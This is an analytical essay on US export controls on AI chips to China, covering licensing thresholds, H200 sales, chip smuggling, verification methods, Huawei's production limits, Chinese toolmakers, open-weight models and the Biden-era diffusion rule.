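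EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light. The next best machines use 193-nanometre light, so a factory without EUV machines must print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Washington can therefore restrict the chips, the factories' services and the machines, either through its own rules or by persuading a few allies.

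Software strengthens Nvidia's position. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's at a common kind of AI arithmetic. They still expect Nvidia to dominate, largely because its programming tools are better and more widely used. A Chinese chip as fast as Nvidia's would face the same software disadvantage.

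### How the rules measure a chip

American rules set their limits mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Chips can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the length gives a chip a similar score at either length.

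In October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, restricted chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had almost the same processors as the restricted A100 and H100 but slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connections, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. It also began to limit performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, because a company could otherwise have split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit.

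Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under a new threshold of 2,400. But TPP doesn't account for memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. Fast memory matters a great deal for running a finished model, so TPP understates how useful the H20 was to Chinese companies.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | B300's advantage | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 11× | Restricted since October 2022 |
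| H20 | 2,368 | 23.6× | Blocked in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 3.5× | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | – | Restricted |

### How many H200s China bought

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a loss of $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few.

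In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much better chip than they could legally buy before. From January 2026 BIS judged each application individually, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Before this decision, the best American chip had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip China could legally buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the decision cut this ratio to 3.54. China had been limited to performance that Nvidia surpassed in 2020, and could now buy performance that Nvidia surpassed in 2024. It could also get about twice as much processing performance for the same money.

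Few H200s reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A week later Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

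Sales then rose briefly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November the company said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland.

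These figures are hard to reconcile. If an H200 costs $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000, and about half of those may have stayed outside the mainland. But 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, so if the report from Hong Kong is right, Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold. In any case, Washington's decision to allow the sales has so far added little to China's supply, mainly because Beijing limited them. Nobody has yet been able to test Huang's argument that large licensed sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

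### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, the administration tightened the controls again with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported the administration was divided over how to regulate chip sales.

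Until a new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Linked data centres count as one. The limit equals about 760 H200 or 215 B300 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Data centres that already provided such services when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

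Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on. The same rule formally ended most of the Biden administration's January 2025 plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, which Trump had never enforced.

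The first effects came quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. Beijing has also begun to respond.

Chris McGuire, who supports stronger controls, expects Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year that would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that this would prevent "future backsliding". After the reversals over the H20 and H200, Chinese buyers could hardly plan on a steady supply of American chips even when Washington allowed the sales.

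### Evidence of delay

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, although its data covered only a minority of the machines. Chinese factories cannot yet make up the difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's capacity to make AI chips was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent by 2027, because Nvidia's capacity was growing faster.

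Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek later explained that its V3.2 model was weaker on world knowledge than the best American models because the company had trained it with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Like Moscow's lobbying against CoCom, these statements are good evidence that the controls hurt, but they don't show how much time China lost.

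Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models differ. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 percent, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

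The gap in test scores between American and Chinese models can shrink even when China is not catching up. If the best American model scored 60, 80, 90 and then 95 out of 100 on a test in successive half-years, a Chinese developer that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by 20 points, then 10, then 5. The gap shrinks because the test is becoming too easy.

A large difference in computing power can produce a short delay when the technology is advancing fast, so a gap of seven months is plausible for a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power. Suppose that better methods cut costs to a quarter each year, as Amodei guessed, and that the leading developers also use four times as much computing power each year. Together, the two improvements are worth a sixteenfold increase in computing power each year, or a doubling every three months. A developer with the same methods but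 half the computing power would be three months behind.

| Share of the leader's computing power | Months behind, if leaders use 4× more computing each year | Months behind, if leaders use no more each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 12 |
| 1/8 | 9 | 18 |
| 1/16 | 12 | 24 |

By this arithmetic, having a fifth of the computing power means a delay of about seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average. The match is partly luck, because the delay depends on how much computing power each developer has, and Chinese developers also learn from American models. But the calculation shows that a short delay is compatible with a severe shortage of chips.

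The controls may explain only part of China's delay. American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway, because they had more money to spend. Until the October 2023 rules, China and other restricted destinations had provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If China would have had a third of America's computing power without the controls, it would have trailed by about five months anyway, and the controls would have added only two more.

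### Restricted chips in China

Nanos and colleagues say SemiAnalysis's data show that restricted chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip and its supporting equipment use between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips, roughly 20 times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered legally.

SemiAnalysis draws part of its evidence from public trade statistics. The value of Taiwanese-made servers that China reports importing is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they went first, so the difference includes servers that travelled through other countries. Many were ordinary servers that can be sold to China legally, but the average price of some shipments was so high that they probably contained AI chips. SemiAnalysis puts the suspicious trade at $11 billion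 or more in 2026. Its estimate of 1.5 gigawatts relies on private data that outsiders cannot check.

If SemiAnalysis is right, smugglers moved more than $10 billion of equipment in a year, an amount Amodei thought they would struggle to hide. Analysts found signs of the smuggling in customs records, but governments did not stop it.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal, but American officials suspect that other chips went to China. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's stock in late 2025, at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia says it has since identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed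 denies smuggling any.

In November 2026 The Business Times reported, in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, that some of Nvidia's most powerful equipment was in a Chinese data centre linked to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American officials reportedly suspect her of having ties to Chinese intelligence.

Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

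McGuire thinks the hearings were mainly meant to find out how many chips had reached China, but Huang did not provide a number. Huang told House investigators "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in a private interview that week, according to the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Chinese developers also seem to be using some of the best chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If Washington could cut off both sources, China would fall about three months further behind in the earlier example. The November rule could therefore matter more than the decision to sell H200s, provided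 BIS can enforce it.

### Checking where chips are

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to check on exported chips. They think governments or companies could introduce these methods within about a year. They rate visits to data centres as highly effective, but the visits take a lot of inspectors' time and require access to private buildings. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake.

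One promising way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a trusted server. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not intrusive, though it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

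Location checks cannot solve the problem of rented computing, because a rented chip may be where its owner said it would be. To find out who is using it, auditors would have to examine how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as medium.

BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so one proposal would leave much of the checking to exporters and accredited private auditors. Nvidia has developed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, for detecting smuggling. McGuire is warier of relying on companies and thinks the Megaspeed case shows the danger. Independent auditors might be a reasonable compromise, as long as exporters could not choose lenient ones.

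The same methods could help governments monitor an international agreement on AI, which would weaken Amodei's objection that nobody could enforce one.

### What the small gap between models proves

Researchers cannot observe how good Chinese models would be if Washington had never restricted chips. The controls also took effect slowly. Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 legally until October 2023, and chips last for years, so developers were still training models on old stock long after the rules changed.

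The shortage may have encouraged Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model on a few thousand H800s and found ways to divide the work that made up for the slow connections between them. It might have done this anyway to save money. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could also use them.

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can take much less computing than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company that relies on distillation, like the Soviet engineers who copied IBM's mainframes, can stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to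 overtake it.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down to work on safety. A Chinese developer that relied on its own chips and ideas would keep advancing and soon catch up, while one that depended on American models would have less to learn from and would also slow down. The size of today's gap does not show which case is closer to the truth.

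Critics see such a small gap after four years of restrictions as evidence that the controls have failed. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Britain tried to keep its textile machinery from rivals during the Industrial Revolution and failed completely. If Chinese developers can make up for missing chips with better methods, tighter rules would add to the costs without delaying them much.

Supporters reply that China has stayed close largely because so many restricted chips got through and its developers could copy American models, so they want Washington to enforce the controls better. Their position could become impossible to disprove if they treat a large gap between American and Chinese AI as proof that controls work and a small one as proof that the United States needs more of them. Critics run a similar risk if they blame the controls for every Chinese advance.

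Recent warnings about encryption suggest that a lead of a few months could be useful. In December 2026 the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. If Chinese developers are nine months from finding the same weaknesses, Americans have nine months to protect their data, though the lead helps only if organisations upgrade in that time. This gives the timing claim some support even without a single decisive period, because a short lead can be valuable each time AI makes a new kind of attack possible.

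The November rule offers a better test of chip controls than the past four years did. If it sharply reduces China's supply of rented and smuggled chips and the delay then grows well beyond nine months, the case for controls will be much stronger. If the supply falls sharply but China stays as close as before, computing power probably matters less than supporters of controls think. The test will be imperfect because American companies are trying to stop distillation at the same time and Chinese factories are making more chips.

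## What China built under the chip controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and a year later it made chips a priority of Made in China 2025, a plan to replace foreign technology in key industries. The Cipher Brief reports an American industry estimate that state support for chips will total well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030. A new Chinese chip factory therefore supports the substitution claim only if China would have built it later, or not at all, without the controls.

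The American chip controls may well have sped up the development of SMIC, China's leading foundry, but they also set Huawei back. Ahmad and Wagner explain in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026) that Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until 2020 and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5-nanometre process. When the controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, it took its designs to SMIC, which would probably not have won such a demanding customer otherwise. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a recent Huawei phone chip made by SMIC and found 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about 18 percent fewer than TSMC's 5-nanometre process offered in 2020.

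### The quality of Chinese chips

SMIC has no EUV machines, but its newest process packs transistors slightly more tightly than an older TSMC process that uses them. It does this by printing the finest lines in more steps, which costs more and creates more chances for error. The chips are also less energy-efficient. One of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much per unit of energy. Some of that difference comes from Apple's designs rather than the factory.

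Outsiders can only estimate SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work. A reply to Triolo published by the Asia Society puts the yield at about a third of TSMC's on a comparable process, with costs 40 to 50 percent higher. Low yields do the most harm to AI chips because they are large. If 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, then with the same number of defects per square millimetre, only about 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre pieces of silicon will work, and about 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre ones. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained two pieces of the larger size, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of the smaller. The research group Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve its yield.

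The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend at the low-precision arithmetic that both chips support. The Ascend compares better on price. If its best version sells for about $20,000, half the likely price of a B300, it can read about as much data from memory per second for each dollar as the B300 can. Some of the work of running a finished AI model depends mainly on how fast the chip reads from memory.

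Morgan Stanley analysts concluded that China's lag in AI chips was smaller than most people thought, DIGITIMES reported in March 2026. One reason for such optimism is that Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them together. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard system links 72. But in a system that large, messages between distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the figures that would show how well the system works.

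### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output will equal about 23 million H100s and Huawei's about 880,000, or less than 4 percent as much.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) was much more optimistic. It estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month on its advanced lines by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of them went to Huawei's AI chips, they would yield tens of millions of pieces of silicon a year. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that Nikkei's sources put China's advanced output much lower in early 2026, at under 20,000 wafers, presumably also per month. The two figures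 may be based on different definitions of "advanced", or one may measure capacity and the other actual output.

Either figure would be enough for Epoch AI's estimate. A wafer has room for about 140 400-square-millimetre pieces, and about 50 of them would work at the yield in the earlier example. With two pieces in each chip, 1.5 million chips would take about 5,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis reached a higher number mainly because it counted the processors SMIC could make, while Epoch AI also accounted for the memory they need.

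The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

| Huawei AI chips in 2026, Epoch AI's estimate | Memory they use |
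|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or earlier smuggling |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

Only about one in six of these chips uses Chinese HBM. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia's HBM advantage will fall to 11 times but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte will rise to nine times, so its output would still be about 100 times as large.

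These forecasts depend on how fast CXMT expands and on chips that nobody has built yet. In September 2026 Huawei said the training version of its next AI chip would arrive three quarters early, but admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 percent as much computing power as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

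Huawei has had more success in replacing Nvidia's sales. It expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. But Huawei has a large share of a small supply. If China could still buy a fifth of Nvidia's output, roughly its share before October 2023, it would get the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, more than five times what Huawei will make. Other Chinese companies add to the supply. Cambricon hoped to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

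The controls may help Huawei more in the long run by giving it demanding users. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI developers find its faults and Nvidia fixes them. Huawei's software is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to keep trying Huawei's, and Huawei learns from each attempt what to improve. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun.

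### Chinese chipmaking machines

The evidence for substitution is stronger in chipmaking equipment. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* estimates that domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 23.2 percent in 2025 and will reach 39 percent by 2030. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) cites a higher 2025 figure from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, 35 percent, which exceeded the official target of 30 percent.

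Analysts also disagree about the size of the market, but that does not explain the gap between these shares. Yole Group values the market at $46.7 billion, which would make domestic sales about $10.8 billion. Deloitte China, cited in Financial News (2026), also gives a domestic share of 35 percent but values the market at $55.9 billion, which would make domestic sales about $19.6 billion. The two must be counting different sales. The higher figure might include machines for packaging and testing chips.

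By either measure, Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly, and the controls probably helped. A factory that might lose access to American machines and spare parts has a good reason to try a local supplier, even a worse one. Beijing also requires chipmakers that expand to buy more than half of their new equipment from Chinese companies, according to a report summarised by TrendForce (2026). The report describes American sanctions as a key catalyst for the shift. But Beijing wanted to replace foreign equipment anyway, and nobody knows what share Chinese toolmakers would have reached without the controls.

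Van Gerven (2026) reports in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* that Chinese companies have advanced fastest in machines that etch silicon or deposit thin layers on it, where their share of the home market has passed 40 percent. They have made the least progress in lithography, where the controls are strictest. Losing foreign suppliers gives China more reason to build its own lithography machines, but they are no easier to build.

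### The cost to American companies

Nvidia has grown rapidly despite losing most of its Chinese business and writing off $4.5 billion when Washington blocked the H20. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of AI processors to Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

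Nvidia might have earned even more with full access to China. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion that quarter, of which licensed sales to China made up only $2.4 billion. If China had still provided a fifth of that business, and sales elsewhere had stayed the same, it would have spent about $26 billion. But Nvidia already struggles to get enough memory, so it would have had to divert many of the chips for China from other customers. The true loss is therefore probably far smaller. The loss would grow if demand elsewhere weakened.

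There is little sign that the lost sales have left Nvidia short of money for research. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter.

Toolmakers have more reason to worry, because a Chinese factory that has learned to use local machines may not go back to foreign ones. If domestic suppliers' share had stayed at 8 percent, foreign companies would have sold China about $7 billion more equipment in 2025, by Yole's figures. That is roughly the most American toolmakers can have lost that year to substitution caused by the controls, since the controls caused only part of the change and Japanese and European firms bore some of the loss. For now, the AI boom is making up for the lost sales. The industry group SEMI expects world sales of wafer-processing equipment to grow by $27 billion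 in 2026.

Triolo cites two American studies that find broader harm. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded in April 2024 that export controls impose significant costs on the firms whose technology they are meant to protect. In November 2024, CSIS warned that the controls were reducing American companies' market share and speeding up China's relative progress. The New York Fed's estimate of American suppliers' lost market value reflects what investors expected. Nvidia's results since then show that actual sales can differ greatly from such expectations, although a smaller supplier without a booming product may have suffered as much as investors feared.

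### Triolo's proposal and the reply

Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy, wants to narrow the controls. The October 2022 rules treated 14- and 16-nanometre processes as advanced even though the leading factories had already reached 7 and 5. He would move the line to 3 or 2 nanometres and restrict only Nvidia's newest generations of AI chips. A technical panel would advise on regular updates. He would also lift all controls on memory chips and the machines that make them.

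He argues that memory needs less advanced lithography than processors do, so Chinese toolmakers can improve their machines in memory factories and then sell them to processor factories. Without the controls, those memory factories would buy American machines. The controls have also limited how much South Korean companies can expand their plants in China during a worldwide memory shortage. Because American engineers had to leave Chinese factories, the US government now knows less about what happens inside them.

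The Asia Society's reply disputes China's "acceleration," arguing that Beijing had been pursuing self-sufficiency since 2014 and that the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse chips just as demand for AI was taking off. The reply accepts that Chinese developers can build good models with few chips, but says they struggle to serve large numbers of users. Zhipu, for example, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of their previous daily level after demand overwhelmed its servers. If Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips, they could serve more customers abroad, and Huawei could export some of the chips it now needs at home. Huawei is already looking for buyers in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

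Epoch AI's figures support the reply on AI chips. Lifting all the memory controls would remove the restriction that now limits Huawei's output most. Triolo's new line for chipmaking would also be hard to enforce, because TSMC uses EUV machines for both its 5- and 3-nanometre processes. But Triolo's point about toolmakers is well supported, and the reply hardly addresses it. Yole finds that the expansion of CXMT and another Chinese memory maker, YMTC, is driving orders for Chinese machines, much as he describes.

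The choice therefore depends partly on timing, as in the earlier example of a rival whose supply starts lower but grows faster. Keeping the memory controls limits China's AI chips for the next few years but probably strengthens its toolmakers for much longer. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that China would probably build its own AI chip industry eventually. He drew the opposite conclusion from Triolo's and wants tighter controls on equipment, since China cannot make advanced chips in quantity without it.

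### Copying code after American policy changes

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to rely on open AI models, which they can run and change without a foreign company's permission. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on GitHub, a website where programmers share code in project folders called repositories. Programmers can copy, or "fork", a repository to use or change the project. The researchers counted these copies in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the new export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

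After these events, developers classed as Chinese made one extra copy a week for every seven repositories related to language models (0.143 per repository), and those classed as American made one for every 83 (0.012 per repository). The difference was largest around the events that restricted access to advanced chips. Jin and colleagues also compared these repositories with others unrelated to language models, which helps to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub as the explanation.

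Jin and colleagues say only that the policies are "associated" with the change, and they are right to be cautious. They did not know where the developers were, so they guessed from the time of day, counting copies made through hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American. The "Chinese" hours cover three quarters of the day and, because GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, include the afternoon in Berlin and Bangalore and ten in the morning in New York.

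Other events may also have caused the copying. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, 24 days after the last of the four policy events, and Chinese developers would probably have rushed to copy related code without any change in US policy. China's government had also been promoting open development since 2015. A better test would use developers' stated locations and compare these weeks with weeks when a company released a major model but US policy did not change.

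### An autocracy's open models

Chinese companies have gained users worldwide by publishing open-weight models, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. According to the Asia Society's reply, Chinese models account for nearly 30 percent of global open-source AI use. Mike Kuiken, of the commission that advises Congress on China, told The Cipher Brief that 17 of the top 20 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, were Chinese. Jin and colleagues found that American developers adopted major open models about as fast as Chinese developers did in the first days after release.

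A shortage of chips makes releasing open-weight models more attractive. A company that sells access to a private model needs chips to run it for every customer, but people who download an open-weight model supply their own. They also improve it. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions of open models often matched or beat the originals on standard tests, although a few of the nearly 1,800 modified versions would score well by luck. Chinese companies had commercial reasons too, since a newcomer can win users by giving its product away, as Google did with its Android phone software.

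This openness has limits. Anyone can download and change the weights, but the developers usually keep their training data private. China's government still censors the internet at home, and it could tell companies to stop publishing new models, though it could not recall those already downloaded. Some American companies also seem reluctant to admit that they use Chinese models. Their researchers mention Qwen and DeepSeek in scientific papers, but Jin and colleagues found almost no mention of either in American patents.

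The success of these models supports the view that openness brings influence, but also shows that an autocracy can use openness selectively. Nvidia and other technology companies argued in 2026 that the United States needed widely used open models of its own to compete, and the Department of Energy started a programme to develop open models for science. In November Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face.

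## AI controls that reached allies, 2025–2026

The American lead in AI depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, so controls on China work only if other governments cooperate. Yet in January 2025 and June 2026, the US government announced AI controls that restricted friendly countries as well as China. Exporters never had to comply with the first set, and the second lasted less than three weeks.

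### The diffusion rule

A week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of worldwide rules for exporting advanced AI chips. Winter-Levy (2025) explains the framework's three tiers in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced AI chips they could import |
|---|---|---|
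| Top | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Essentially no limit |
| Middle | Most of the world | About 50,000 per country through 2027, or 100,000 with an American agreement |
| Bottom | China and other adversaries | Effectively none |

The caps had large exceptions. According to the White House (2025), orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. A middle-tier company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Approved cloud companies from the United States and the top tier could build data centres in most of the world, but could put no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one middle-tier country. The approved American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

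An approved American cloud company that owned a million chips could put 70,000 of them in Poland. These would not count toward the Polish cap of 50,000, which all buyers in Poland without special approval had to share. The rule therefore limited who could own chips in Poland more than how many the country could have.

The rule also controlled the weights (trained parameters) of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Winter-Levy says no existing model met that threshold. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that it exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Controlling those weaker closed models would have achieved little, because anyone could download a better one.

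Biden's officials worried that Chinese companies were renting restricted chips abroad or building foreign data centres through shell companies. They also wanted other countries to rely on American technology instead of China's. The Emirati company G42 had shown that this was possible when it sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips. But that deal took months to negotiate, and officials wanted standard terms they could offer to everyone.

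The rule split America's allies between tiers, with 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27 in the middle one, going by Data Center Dynamics' list of top-tier countries. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, arguing that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Officials replied that China had no large supply of AI chips to export. Huawei's shortages in 2026 suggest that the officials were right, at least for the first two years.

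The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Because the rule's caps never applied, nobody knows how those countries would have responded.

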